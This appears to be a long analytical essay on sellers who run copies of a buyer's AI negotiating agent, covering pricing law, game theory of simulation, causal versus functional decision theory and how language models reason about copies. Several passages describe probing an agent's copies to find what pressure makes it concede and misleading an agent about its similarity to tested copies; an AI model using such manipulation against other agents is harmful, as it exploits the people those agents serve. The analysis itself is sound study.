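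The EU's Consumer Rights Directive, as amended in 2019, requires traders to tell consumers when they have personalised a price through automated decision-making. Dubé and Misra write that the EU's general data-protection law requires firms to explain in plain language how they use personal data, and may also require them to get consent before personalising prices.

### Whether these laws cover copies of an agent

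The US measures described here apply when a seller uses a consumer's personal data. None mentions running another party's AI model, so whether they cover a copy depends mostly on what the seller puts into it. The New York City bill, which has the most detailed definitions, covers prices that an algorithm sets wholly or partly from personal data, where different customers get different prices for the same product. It defines personal data to include anything that someone could reasonably link, even indirectly, to a specific consumer or device.

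A seller could test a public model with invented buyers, learn that a particular form of pressure makes it concede, and then use that pressure on every customer's agent while asking them all for the same price. The New York City ban would probably not apply, because the seller would have used no real consumer's data and would not have varied the price. New York State's disclosure rule would not apply either, because its definition of personalised pricing also depends on personal data, as Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349-A* shows.

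The answer changes if the seller gives the copy a real customer's purchase history and sets that customer's price from the results. The copy is then part of an algorithm that uses personal data to set an individual price, which the New York City bill prohibits. The bill exempts discounts such as loyalty schemes and student prices, but none of these exemptions would cover a higher price based on a rehearsal. In New York State, the seller would have to display the notice, but the customer would not learn from it that the seller had rehearsed against their agent.

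It is less clear whether the ban applies when the seller starts with invented buyers and uses the real agent's replies to estimate its owner's limit. Those replies come from a conversation about a specific customer's purchase, so they seem to fit the bill's broad definition of personal data. Under that reading, the ban could cover almost any software that haggles, because such software adjusts its price to each buyer's offers. A court might prefer a narrower reading.

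The FTC's disclosure policy depends on what consumers expect. The agency accepts that personalised prices are a long-established norm in some markets, and people who send an agent to haggle presumably expect prices to vary. The FTC could more easily pursue a seller for deception if the seller falsely told the agent that everyone pays $95. It can also act against a practice as unfair if the practice causes substantial harm, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that harm, and the benefits do not outweigh it. Secret rehearsal could meet the second condition, since the agent's owner has no way of detecting it and so cannot avoid it. But the FTC's draft deals with personal data and does not apply this test to copies of an agent.

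Business buyers may have less protection, because most of these rules concern consumers. ZipRecruiter's customers, for instance, were all employers. A company whose purchasing agent negotiates a large contract might have to rely on the contract itself or on the terms under which the developer supplies the model.

Violations would also be hard to prove. The New York City bill would require businesses that use surveillance pricing or offer custom discounts to tell customers, on request, what personal data they considered and how. But a seller that had tested its offers only on invented buyers could truthfully say that its tests used no personal data.

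## When being simulated helps the agent that is simulated

A seller who can run the buyer's agent may earn less than one who can't. If the seller runs a copy and finds that it refuses every price above $41, and has no reason to doubt the result, the seller's most profitable price is $41. The agent could have said in conversation that it would refuse any higher price, but the seller would have had no reason to believe it.

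### A game in which one player can look first

Kovařík and colleagues start from any game in which two players each choose from a fixed list of actions, and they add one action, simulating, to the first player's list. A first player who simulates pays a cost *c*, secretly learns what the second player will do, and makes the best response. If *u*₁(*a*, *b*) is the first player's payoff when the two play *a* and *b*, simulating earns

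maxₐ *u*₁(*a*, *b*) − *c*.

In the running example, the seller is the simulator and the buyer's agent is the simulated player. The agent's action is its whole acceptance rule.

Suppose first that *c* is negative, meaning that someone pays the first player to simulate. Simulating then earns the first player the best available payoff plus the subsidy, whatever the second player does, so the first player always simulates. The second player can count on this, so it becomes the leader and picks the action that gives it the highest payoff given the first player's best response.

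When the cost of simulating is exactly zero, simulating is no better than guessing correctly. The leader's outcome is still an equilibrium, but there can be other equilibria in which the first player doesn't always simulate. If the cost is high enough, nobody simulates, and the game is played as if simulation were unavailable.

An owner can lower the cost of simulation by publishing the agent's instructions, or even by paying the other side to read them. But in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) doubt that the cost can reach zero in practice, because the other side will always be tempted to save effort or keep part of the payment.

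### The commitment game

An example from the 2023 paper shows how the ability to simulate the other player can hurt the player who has it. Only the row player can simulate. Each cell gives the row player's payoff, followed by the column player's.

| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays U** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Row plays D** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player prefers L whatever the row player does, because L gives it 1 instead of 0 if the row player plays D, and 3 instead of 2 otherwise. The row player expects L and plays D, so the row player gets 2 and the column player gets 1.

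Now suppose the row player is certain to simulate. If the column player chooses L, the row player answers with D and the column player gets 1. If the column player chooses R, the row player answers with U and the column player gets 2. The column player therefore chooses R, and the row player's payoff falls from 2 to 1.

Once the column player has settled on R, the row player can get at most 1, so declining to look won't recover the lost point. To recover it, the row player would have to convince the column player beforehand that it won't look.

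When simulation is free, the old outcome of 2 and 1 is also still an equilibrium, but it is fragile because simulating is better than playing D without simulating if there is any chance that the column player will choose R by mistake. Subsidising simulation removes the old equilibrium.

When simulation has a small positive cost *c*, the game still has an equilibrium close to the leader's outcome. The row player simulates half the time and otherwise plays U, while the column player plays L with probability *c*/2 and otherwise plays R. The column player still gets 2, and the row player gets 1 − *c*/2.

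### The buyer as leader

In the running example, suppose the owner knows the item costs the seller $40. The seller reads the agent's rule and asks for the price that earns the most.

| Highest price the agent accepts | Price the seller asks | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 | $0 | $60 |
| $70 | $70 | $30 | $30 |
| $41 | $41 | $59 | $1 |
| $39 | No sale | $0 | $0 |

A buyer whose agent accepts any price up to $100 earns nothing, while one whose agent refuses anything above $41 earns $59. The limit has to leave the seller some profit, so the buyer needs a good estimate of the seller's cost. If the item actually cost the seller $45, the $41 limit would prevent a sale worth $55 to the two sides together.

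A price of $41 was already one of the many equilibria of the ultimatum game, but without a copy the seller would doubt that the agent would refuse $75. Running a copy lets the seller test a price of $75 and see the copy refuse. The real agent has to refuse as well, and causal and functional decision theory disagree about whether a rational agent would.

The seller must also be able to see the rule. If the owner writes the $41 maximum in a private prompt, the copy may not have it, and both sides may lose the deal. A tough rule therefore works best when it is trained into the model, because every copy then has it. Publishing the prompt is less reliable. Kovařík and colleagues point out that a party might share fake code or change the code after sharing it. A seller who suspects the published rule isn't the real one may try $75 anyway.

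Owners often won't know whether the seller has a copy of their agent. Suppose a seller without one asks $70. The $41 rule earns $59 if the seller has a copy and nothing if it doesn't, while a rule that accepts up to $70 earns $30 either way. The $41 rule is better only if the chance that the seller has a copy is above 30/59, or about 51%.

*How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) finds a similar threshold in an example with two competing firms. The first firm can earn 7 by committing to a high output that the second firm sees, compared with 6 when both choose blindly. In a pure-strategy equilibrium, the first firm commits only if the second has at least a three-in-four chance of seeing the commitment. If the chance is two in three or less, both firms act as they would when choosing blindly.

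### Games in which the simulated player loses

The $41 rule works because a refusal costs the seller money too. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so the simulated player cannot make this kind of threat. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in such games simulation never makes the simulator worse off or the simulated player better off, whatever the cost of simulating.

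In one example, each player picks a whole number from 1 to *N*. The simulated player pays $1 if the numbers match and receives $1 if they don't. With ten numbers, a simulator that has to guess loses an average of 80 cents a round, while one that can simulate for free wins $1 every round.

The result depends on the simulator learning the exact number, including the outcome of any random choice. In the 2024 paper, Kovařík and colleagues consider a simulator that learns only the probabilities. If a program plays rock, paper, scissors at random, a player who can predict its actual move wins every time, but a player who learns only that each move has a one-in-three chance gains nothing.

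A seller with copies of a language model is usually in the weaker position because it can learn how often the agent accepts a price but not what the agent will do in the real sale. von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, show that a leader who can commit to probabilities does at least as well in equilibrium as when both players choose at once. An agent that can randomise unpredictably is therefore at less risk from a seller that learns its rule and chooses the best offer against it.

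Simulation can also leave both players worse off when cooperation depends on keeping a secret. In another example from Kovařík and colleagues, one player invites the other to join a business that would earn them 100 each. The invited player would put the money in an account protected by a four-letter password. The first player could earn 200 by guessing the password and stealing the money, but a wrong guess would lead to prison and a payoff of −999.

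There are 456,976 possible passwords, so without simulation the first player doesn't guess and both earn 100. If the first player can cheaply simulate the choice of password, theft is certain to succeed, so the invited player expects it and declines the business. When simulation reveals only probabilities, a randomly generated password protects the money again. A company might likewise refuse to send an agent with trade secrets in its memory to a negotiation if the other side could read that memory.

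### What a positive cost changes

Simulation can benefit both sides when the simulated player needs to be trusted. In the 2023 paper's trust game, Alice has $100,000 in savings and can let an AI from a company called Bobble manage them. If the AI cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split equally. If it defects, Bobble takes the full $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects the AI to defect, so she declines and neither side gains.

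Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI. There is an equilibrium in which she simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts Bobble blindly, while Bobble defects 7% of the time. Two calculations hold it together:

- If Alice trusts blindly, she has a 7% chance of losing $100,000. That is an expected loss of $7,000, exactly what it costs to avoid it.
- If Bobble cooperates, it earns $25,000 for certain. If it defects, it earns $150,000 only in the one case in six where Alice hasn't looked, which is also $25,000 on average.

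Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. If simulation cost $1,000 instead, Alice would still simulate five times in six, the rate that keeps Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting. But Bobble would defect only 1% of the time, which would raise Alice's gain to $23,750.

Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If both players would do better with the simulated player as leader than in any equilibrium of the original game, then simulation that uses few enough resources creates an equilibrium in which both gain (setting aside certain ties between best responses). The result doesn't guarantee that the players will reach this equilibrium. In the trust game, Bobble may still defect so often that Alice walks away without running the simulation.

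This benefit can disappear when the simulator learns only probabilities. In the 2024 version of the trust game, the profit is $40,000, a defection costs Alice $100,000, and simulation costs $2,000. An AI that cooperates 85% of the time would earn Alice just enough to cover the simulation. But once she has spent the $2,000, she will trust any AI that cooperates more than about 83.3% of the time, so Bobble has a reason to lower its cooperation rate to that level. Alice expects this and doesn't pay for the simulation, so the outcome is the same as if simulation were unavailable.

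The same problem arises in bargaining. Suppose learning the agent's rule costs the seller 13 cents, the earlier estimate for eight probes. The owner could leave the seller a profit of 20 cents to make the probes worthwhile. But a seller who has already paid for them will accept even one cent, so the owner does better with a rule that refuses anything above $40.01. A seller who expects that rule won't spend 13 cents to confirm it. Kovařík and colleagues prove in the 2024 paper that when the simulated player sees the other's move before answering, as a buyer sees the price, this kind of simulation never creates an equilibrium that is better for both sides.

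Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, find a related weakness in many standard games. If the follower has to pay even a small amount to observe the leader, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the leader's action were hidden. The leader's advantage returns in models where players are not fully rational.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer object that such results require the follower to be certain of what the leader will do without looking. Any real doubt gives the follower a reason to pay to look. Suppose half the agents a seller meets accept up to $99, and the other half are tough and refuse anything above $41. A seller who doesn't look should ask everyone for $99, which earns $29.50 on average and loses every sale to a tough agent. A seller who looks asks each agent for the most it will accept and earns $30 on average. The extra 50 cents more than covers the 13 cents it costs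 to look, so the seller looks and the owners of the tough agents pay $41.

At these prices, testing an agent is worthwhile for the seller whenever between 13% and about 99.8% of the agents it meets are tough. The objection seems right for AI negotiators, because models differ widely in how they bargain and developers keep updating them, so few sellers could be sure of an agent's bargaining rule without testing the agent.

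### The seller has to best-respond

The $59 gain depends on a seller who accepts $1 because the alternative is nothing. Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulator always best-responds to what it learns and makes no commitment of its own, and acknowledge that this limits where their results apply. If the seller instead commits to refusing less than half the surplus, the buyer's $41 rule produces no sale.

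People often behave like that second seller. In *Information acquisition in the ultimatum game*, Poulsen and Tan (2006) let proposers learn the responder's minimum acceptable offer for free before making their own. In theory, proposers should look and then offer exactly the minimum, so responders should demand and get most of the money. As the experiment went on, more proposers looked, and more of them used what they learned to maximise their earnings. But most of those who looked refused to offer more than half, and a substantial share of proposers never looked. The option to look therefore reduced proposers' average earnings only slightly.

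The loss could grow over time. Poulsen (2007), in *Information and endogenous first mover advantages in the ultimatum game*, models a population in which more successful strategies spread. Responders end up with a larger share when information about the minimum offers they will accept is cheaper and more reliable. Each proposer benefits from having the information, but proposers as a group lose because it rewards responders for being tough. Sellers who run copies could face the same problem if the agents' developers or owners notice that stubborn agents get better prices.

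Current language models don't reliably best-respond either, though they tend to err in the buyer's favour. In the car negotiations run by Cosentino and colleagues, when buyers and sellers wanted different options for features such as the interior or the warranty, buyers got their choice 63% to 91% of the time, depending on the feature. Sellers who gave way on the model or the interior didn't get a noticeably higher price in return. A buyer facing such a seller may do well without any special rule, but a seller that calculates its price from a copy's answers is much closer to the best-responding seller in the theory.

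## Causal and functional reasoning when any offer may be a test

A rule of refusing every price above $70 helps the owner only if the agent keeps to it. Suppose a seller asks $99. If an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) believes the offer is real, it accepts, because it can no longer change the price and a $1 gain is better than nothing. A copy that believes its offer is real accepts for the same reason, so the seller asks the real agent for $99. The agent is right about what it can still cause, but its owner gets only $1 of the $60 surplus.

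### The functional argument

Yudkowsky and Soares think the agent should instead follow functional decision theory (FDT) and choose a single answer for itself and its copies. Their first example is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent and her perfect psychological twin choose in separate rooms. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

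A CDT agent defects, because defecting brings an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does. The twin reasons identically, so both leave with $1,000. An FDT agent expects the shared reasoning to reach the same conclusion in both rooms, so it compares $1,000,000 from mutual cooperation with $1,000 from mutual defection, and cooperates.

Neither twin affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which both show 7,336 when someone enters 6,288 + 1,048. They call this kind of link subjunctive dependence. The link weakens but does not disappear if one calculator sometimes makes errors.

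The buyer's agent and its copy are linked in the same way. Suppose the seller tests $99 on one copy, then asks the real agent for $99 if the copy accepts and $70 if it refuses. The owner gains $1 if the procedure returns "accept" and $30 if it returns "refuse". An FDT agent therefore refuses $99 in both the test and the real sale, and a best-responding seller never asks it for $99. Yudkowsky describes the same outcome when two players divide $10. A proposer who simulates such a responder finds that it turns down anything below $9, and so offers $9. The responder gets the leader's payoff without committing to anything beforehand.

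A seller who can predict a CDT agent may be able to make it lose money. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagine a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each and lets the buyer take at most one. She has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. The box the buyer takes holds $3 only 25% of the time, so the buyer loses an average of 25 cents per purchase.

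A CDT agent that knows all this still buys a box. It treats the contents as fixed and knows that the seller filled at least one box, so it must think that one of the boxes has at least an even chance of holding $3. That makes the box worth at least 50 cents more than its price. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a seller with the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly.

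Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, replies that a causal agent should judge an option by the beliefs it has when it chooses. By then, its choosing a box is evidence that the box is empty, so buying one is never rational. This version of CDT may avoid the trap with the boxes, but it still accepts $99, because at that moment the owner gains a dollar by accepting.

### When the agent may be the copy

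The case for accepting assumed that the agent believes the offer is real. If a copy cannot tell a test from a real sale, the real agent may not be able to either. A CDT agent that might be the copy has an ordinary causal reason to refuse, because a copy's refusal would lower the price the seller asks later.

Suppose again that one probe at $99 sets the real price at either $99 or $70, and that the agent wants the best final outcome for its owner. Let *c* be the probability the agent assigns to being in the probe.

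| | If this is the probe | If this is the real sale |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept $99** | Real price $99, owner gains $1 | Owner gains $1 |
| **Refuse $99** | Real price $70, owner gains $30 | Owner gains $0 |

Accepting earns $1 either way, while refusing earns 30*c* dollars on average. Refusing is better once *c* exceeds 1/30, or about 3.3%. If there is one probe and one real conversation that look the same, setting *c* to one half seems reasonable. Refusing then earns $15 on average, compared with $1 for accepting.

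The agent needs more confidence that it is in the probe to refuse a less greedy offer. Accepting a price *p* gains the owner 100 − *p* dollars, so refusing is better only if *c* is above (100 − *p*)/30. To refuse an offer of $85, the agent must think it is more likely than not in the probe.

This reasoning also requires the copy to pursue its real owner's interests. The seller writes the copy's prompt and may invent an owner for it. A copy that pursues only the invented owner's interests will accept $99. Kovarik and colleagues assume in their model that simulated agents care only about their effect on the real world, but developers don't have to build negotiators that way.

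Repeated testing causes a deeper problem for the CDT agent. Suppose the seller tests 50 copies with an asking price of $99. Asking $99 earns more than asking $70 if the real agent accepts more than 30/59 of the time, so the seller asks $99 if at least 26 copies accept. If an agent expects the other copies to accept, its own refusal would leave 49 acceptances and the same price. Refusing achieves nothing in a probe and costs $1 in the real sale, so the agent accepts, and so do all the copies. If the copies all expected each other to refuse, none would gain by accepting, but CDT gives them no way to move from all accepting to all refusing.

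An FDT agent treats the 50 answers as a single choice and refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that a voter whose vote will not decide an election may still have reason to vote if many others reason the same way. The causal reply therefore works better against a seller who runs one decisive test than against one who samples many times, as a seller dealing with a language model usually has to.

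### An offer the agent knows to be real

Now suppose the seller can prove that the conversation is real. For instance, the owner's bank might confirm to the agent that the payment is ready, through a channel that the seller cannot imitate. (A confirmation that the seller could fake would prove nothing, because the seller could show it to a copy too.)

The probability *c* is now zero, so a CDT agent that would have refused $99 a moment earlier accepts it. Anyone who knows the agent follows CDT can work this out, so the seller does not need to test it on a copy. The seller's best plan is to supply the proof and then ask $99.

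Kovarik and colleagues find the same weakness in a prisoner's dilemma. Two agents first watch a simulation of themselves playing, then play for real. Mutual defection is still the only equilibrium outcome, because agents who have watched a simulation know they are real. Cooperation becomes possible when the simulated agents also watch a simulation first, and so on at each level, with a small chance each time that the device does not run another. An agent that has watched a simulation then can't be sure it is real.

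The proof costs the CDT agent's owner $29 by raising the price from $70 to $99. The owner would do better with an agent that cannot check whether its conversations are real. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, one advantage of FDT is that an FDT agent never has a reason to avoid information.

An FDT agent still refuses if the seller's price is likely enough to depend on the agent's answer. Let *s* be the chance, before any offer arrives, that the seller will predict how the agent would answer a proven offer of $99 and set the price accordingly. Otherwise, the seller asks $99 whatever the agent would answer. A policy of refusing earns 30*s* dollars on average and a policy of accepting earns $1, so refusing is again better when *s* is above 1/30. Proof that the conversation is real reduces *c* to zero but doesn't change *s*, which is why the two theories give different answers here.

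But the offer is evidence about the seller. A seller who had correctly predicted a refusal would not have asked $99, so this seller probably made no prediction or a wrong one. The FDT agent sets this evidence aside because it chooses the answer that does best on average across all the sellers it might have met. Most objections to FDT concern this step.

### Committing before the seller makes copies

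Defenders of CDT can answer that the agent should have committed earlier. A commitment to refuse that comes before the prediction has a causal effect on it, so CDT recommends committing. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that a CDT agent would even pay to commit this way. In the running example, it would pay up to $29.

The developer is well placed to do this, because training comes before any copy exists. If the developer trains a model to refuse $99, the training causes every copy to refuse, and the refusals cause sellers to ask for less. CDT and FDT therefore recommend building largely the same negotiator, even though they differ on how it should respond to a real offer of $99.

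In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) defends a view of this kind, which he calls global CDT. It assesses acts and dispositions separately by their consequences. Accepting $99 can then be the right act even if the right disposition is to refuse it.

Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, suggests instead an agent that follows CDT but cares about things besides money. Under CDT, a person whose pride makes them prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer will refuse to pay. In the running example, the developer could make the agent count any price above $70 as an extra $30 loss. The agent would then refuse to pay $99, because the $1 gain is smaller than the $30 loss, and would refuse even $71, where the gain is $29. It would also refuse $99 from a shop that charges everyone $99 and has never tested anyone, whereas an FDT agent that knew this would accept.

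A commitment to refuse can come too late to change a seller's price. Suppose a developer releases a model on Monday, a seller tests copies of it on Tuesday and settles on $99, and an owner starts using the model on Wednesday. A commitment made on Wednesday cannot change that price, so CDT recommends it only for its effect on later sales. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an FDT agent needs no commitment, because it can adopt the best disposition when the choice arises.

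Oesterheld and Conitzer consider changing CDT to make the agent always follow the plan it would have committed to at an earlier time, but they find it hard to say which earlier time should count. If it is the time of the agent's first decision, a trivial choice such as whether to eat a peppermint can change what the agent should do days later. A negotiator that had answered an unrelated email before the seller copied it might have to refuse $99, while one that started work an hour later would have to accept.

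### Objections to refusing a real offer

Schwarz's main objection to FDT uses a blackmail case. You have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep it secret for a single payment of $1. You will never be in a similar situation again. Under FDT, you should not pay, because blackmailers rarely target people who would refuse. Schwarz finds this advice insane, since you are already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be. Similarly, an agent facing a real offer of $99 cannot choose to receive an offer of $70.

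Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises, and agrees that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average than purely selfish CDT ones. He disputes that this average is the right test of a rational choice. But it is close to what matters to an owner choosing an agent to make many purchases.

MacAskill's objection is a more extreme case. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation chose the right one. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion times, and she left a note saying that she predicted you would choose the right box. Under FDT, you should take the left box despite the bomb.

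MacAskill concludes that FDT violates the basic principle that you should choose the act with the best result when you know for certain what each act will bring. Refusing an offer of $99 that is certainly real also violates this principle, though the refusal costs only a dollar.

In comments on the essay, Abram Demski replies that the objection relies on knowing the outcome and leaves out the odds stated in the case. An agent disposed to take the left box pays nothing and survives in all but one of a trillion trillion cases, while an agent disposed to take the right box always pays $100. Demski compares the complaint to that of a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds and lost. His reply defends the disposition but does not explain why someone who can see the bomb should still act on it.

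Another commenter asks what the simulation saw. If it also saw a bomb, you cannot tell whether you are the simulation, and what you should do depends on whom you care about. A selfish person takes the right box, because the bomb can burn only a real person. Someone who cares equally about all their copies takes the left box. This makes the case less troubling for a negotiator, which is supposed to serve its owner rather than itself.

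Critics also point out that FDT agents do badly in a world that punishes them for using FDT. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) gives the example of a government that tortures everyone who believes in the theory. A commenter replies that one can invent such a world for any decision theory, and that FDT's advantage is meant to hold only for fair problems. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the outcome depends on what the agent does or would do, not on how it decides. A seller who sets prices by testing copies is fair in this sense because the seller responds only to the copies' answers. Schwarz doubts that anyone can define fairness without assuming that FDT is right.

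### When the copy has a different prompt

FDT also has a gap in its definition. The agent has to suppose that its decision function returns an answer it does not return, which is like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336. Schwarz objects that anything follows from a false mathematical statement, so the supposition gives no usable guidance. He suggests that the agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that refuses, which is at least possible. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) defines the theories more precisely by drawing decision problems as causal graphs, but someone still has to decide whether the agent and the copy belong to the same part of the graph.

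MacAskill argues that there may be no fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm. He describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. The two calculators run the same algorithm if the minus sign means "positive" in that country and different ones if it means "negative", but nothing in the machines themselves determines which it means.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, require an exact copy to have the same base model, quantization (how coarsely the weights are rounded), surrounding software and prompt. A seller who guesses the owner's instructions can match at best the first three.

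Suppose the real agent's prompt sets a $100 limit and the seller's prompt for the copy sets an $80 limit. If the prompt is part of the function, the two run different functions, and the copy may give the FDT agent no reason to refuse an offer. If the prompt is an input, they run the same function on different inputs, and the agent has to know whether refusing with a $100 limit goes along with being tougher with an $80 limit. Schwarz points out that FDT does not settle such questions.

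A workable answer is to treat the link between agents' choices as a matter of degree. Kundu and colleagues define a similarity value *b*, the probability that another agent changes its strategy in the same way if this one does. At *b* = 0, their theory gives the standard Nash equilibrium, in which each player takes the other's choice as fixed. At *b* = 1, identical agents choose the action that is best for all of them if they all take it.

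We can apply this to the agent and the copy, assuming that the copy accepts if it does not follow the agent's choice. Refusing a price *p* is then better if *b* is above (100 − *p*)/30. FDT's vagueness about what counts as the same function therefore matters little for the greediest offers, since a 4% link is enough at $99. It matters a good deal for moderate offers, because at $75 the link must be above 83%, and a wrong guess about the prompt could easily bring it below that.

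### What language models do

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues introduced a set of questions about such problems, now called DTBench. Epoch AI counts 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 about the model's own attitudes. Kundu and colleagues credit Oesterheld's group with first finding that more capable models lean towards evidential decision theory (EDT), under which an agent chooses the act it would most like to learn it had chosen. Anthropic found the same pattern when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7.

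A model that leans towards EDT may still accept $99. EDT and FDT both recommend cooperating with a twin, but Yudkowsky points out that an EDT agent accepts a low offer in the ultimatum game. Once it has seen the offer, refusing is no longer evidence about what the offer will be. DTBench does little to distinguish the two theories here. Cooper sorted 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 departed at least partly from the EDT answer, and judged that EDT and FDT clearly differed on only three.

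In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred functional decision theory in 100 out of 100 answers.

Kundu and colleagues tested models' choices rather than their opinions by having nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100%, with ten runs at each level.

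| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rose |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 | From never at 0% to always, reached between 60% and 80% similarity |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaked at 70% of runs at 80% similarity, then fell to none |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Never |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every level, rising slowly |

Models that cooperated often treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and calculated their expected gain from it. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whom it could not influence, even when the score was 100%.

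When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. An ordinary owner's prompt does not mention copies either, so a buyer's agent may well reason causally about a price even if it would endorse FDT in a philosophical discussion. The models' choices also depended more on what they were told than on whether it was true, and Gemini and Claude responded even to similarity scores that came from random noise. A seller might therefore make an agent less firm by telling it that the model in the tests was nothing like it.

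Training can push models towards causal decision theory (CDT). Researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against other instances of itself. They sampled 16 attempts at each problem, scored each by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. Cooperating can never beat the average, because defecting does better against the same opponents. After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from evidential decision theory (EDT) to CDT and two the other way.

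The researchers chose this set-up to make the effect easy to observe, and they do not know how strong it is in commercial training. But the same arithmetic applies to bargaining. If a developer trains a negotiator on groups of attempts that all face a fixed offer of $99, accepting earns $1 and refusing earns nothing, so training reinforces accepting. Refusing would earn more only if the simulated seller set its prices according to how the agent responds.

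## Rules for refusing poor offers and what they cost

An agent's owner or developer has to decide which offers the agent will refuse, whichever decision theory it follows. Suppose a seller has run copies of the agent to work out its acceptance rule, and asks the price that earns the seller the most.

### A fixed threshold when the seller's cost is unknown

The $41 rule worked because the owner knew that the item cost the seller $40. Now suppose the owner knows only that the cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $80. The agent accepts every price up to a threshold *t* and refuses anything higher. A seller whose cost is below *t* asks exactly *t*, and a seller with a higher cost can't make a profit and walks away. For thresholds up to $80, the buyer expects to gain

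(100 − *t*) × *t*/80.

| Threshold | Sellers who can sell | Buyer's gain per sale | Buyer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 37.5% | $70 | $26.25 |
| $50 | 62.5% | $50 | $31.25 |
| $70 | 87.5% | $30 | $26.25 |
| $80 | 100% | $20 | $20.00 |
| $99 | 100% | $1 | $1.00 |

The best threshold is $50. Raising it by a dollar would bring in one more seller out of every 80, worth about $50 to the buyer, but the agent would pay an extra dollar to each of the 50 who would have sold anyway.

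Under this rule, the buyer loses the sale with the 37.5% of sellers whose cost is above $50. The buyer would otherwise pay up to $100, so a deal was possible with all of them, and each lost sale wastes an average of $35 of surplus.

Riley and Zeckhauser (1983), in *Optimal Selling Strategies*, studied the mirror image of this problem, in which a seller meets buyers with unknown limits. They proved that if the seller can commit to any strategy, and both sides care only about their average gain, no form of haggling beats naming one price and turning away anyone who refuses it. Haggling lets the seller charge keen buyers more, but it also encourages buyers to refuse a high price in the hope of a lower one, and the seller loses more from those refusals than it gains from the higher prices.

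The same thing happens if the buyer's agent always accepts $50 and accepts $70 half the time. Sellers with costs between $50 and $70 can now sometimes sell. But any seller whose cost is above $30 earns more from an even chance of $70 than from a certain $50, so sellers with costs between $30 and $50 also ask for $70. The buyer's expected gain falls from $31.25 to $26.25.

Riley and Zeckhauser remark that the ideal strategy for a vendor who can get away with it is to claim that the price is fixed and lower it only when the sale would otherwise be lost. An agent can't get away with a bluff like this against a seller who has a copy of the agent, because the seller can test the copy and see it give way.

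### Refusing unfair prices at random

A threshold does badly when the two sides honestly disagree about what is fair. If the agent refuses to pay more than $70 and the seller is convinced that $76 is fair, both get nothing.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, suggested accepting a deal you consider unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would under the deal you consider fair. If the fair deal gives each side 12 and failure gives each side 8, accepting 11 for yourself and 13 for the other side would reward people for having skewed ideas of fairness. You can safely accept 10 for yourself and 11 for the other side, because by insisting on its terms the other side ends up with less than 12.

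In a sale at a single price, every dollar the buyer loses goes to the seller, so no price leaves both sides worse off. Refusing at random can leave both worse off, because they may end up without a deal. In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky proposes that the responder always accept a fair offer, and accept an unfair one with a probability that makes the proposer expect slightly less than from a fair offer. For example, if the proposer offers $4 out of $10 and keeps $6, the responder accepts with 83% probability. The proposer then expects $4.98, compared with $5 from an even split.

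In the running example, the fair price is $70 and gives the seller $30. The agent accepts a higher price *p* with a probability just under 30/(*p* − 40).

| Price asked | Chance of acceptance (just under) | Seller expects (just under) | Buyer expects (about) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $76 | 83% | $30 | $20 |
| $80 | 75% | $30 | $15 |
| $90 | 60% | $30 | $6 |
| $99 | 51% | $30 | $0.50 |

With a $70 threshold, both sides would get nothing at any of these prices. But a best-responding seller asks $70 whichever rule the buyer uses. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an essay about Yudkowsky's idea, makes this point and adds that the random rule gives over-optimistic opponents an excuse to try a bad offer. Random refusal therefore helps only with sellers who would ask more than $70 under either rule.

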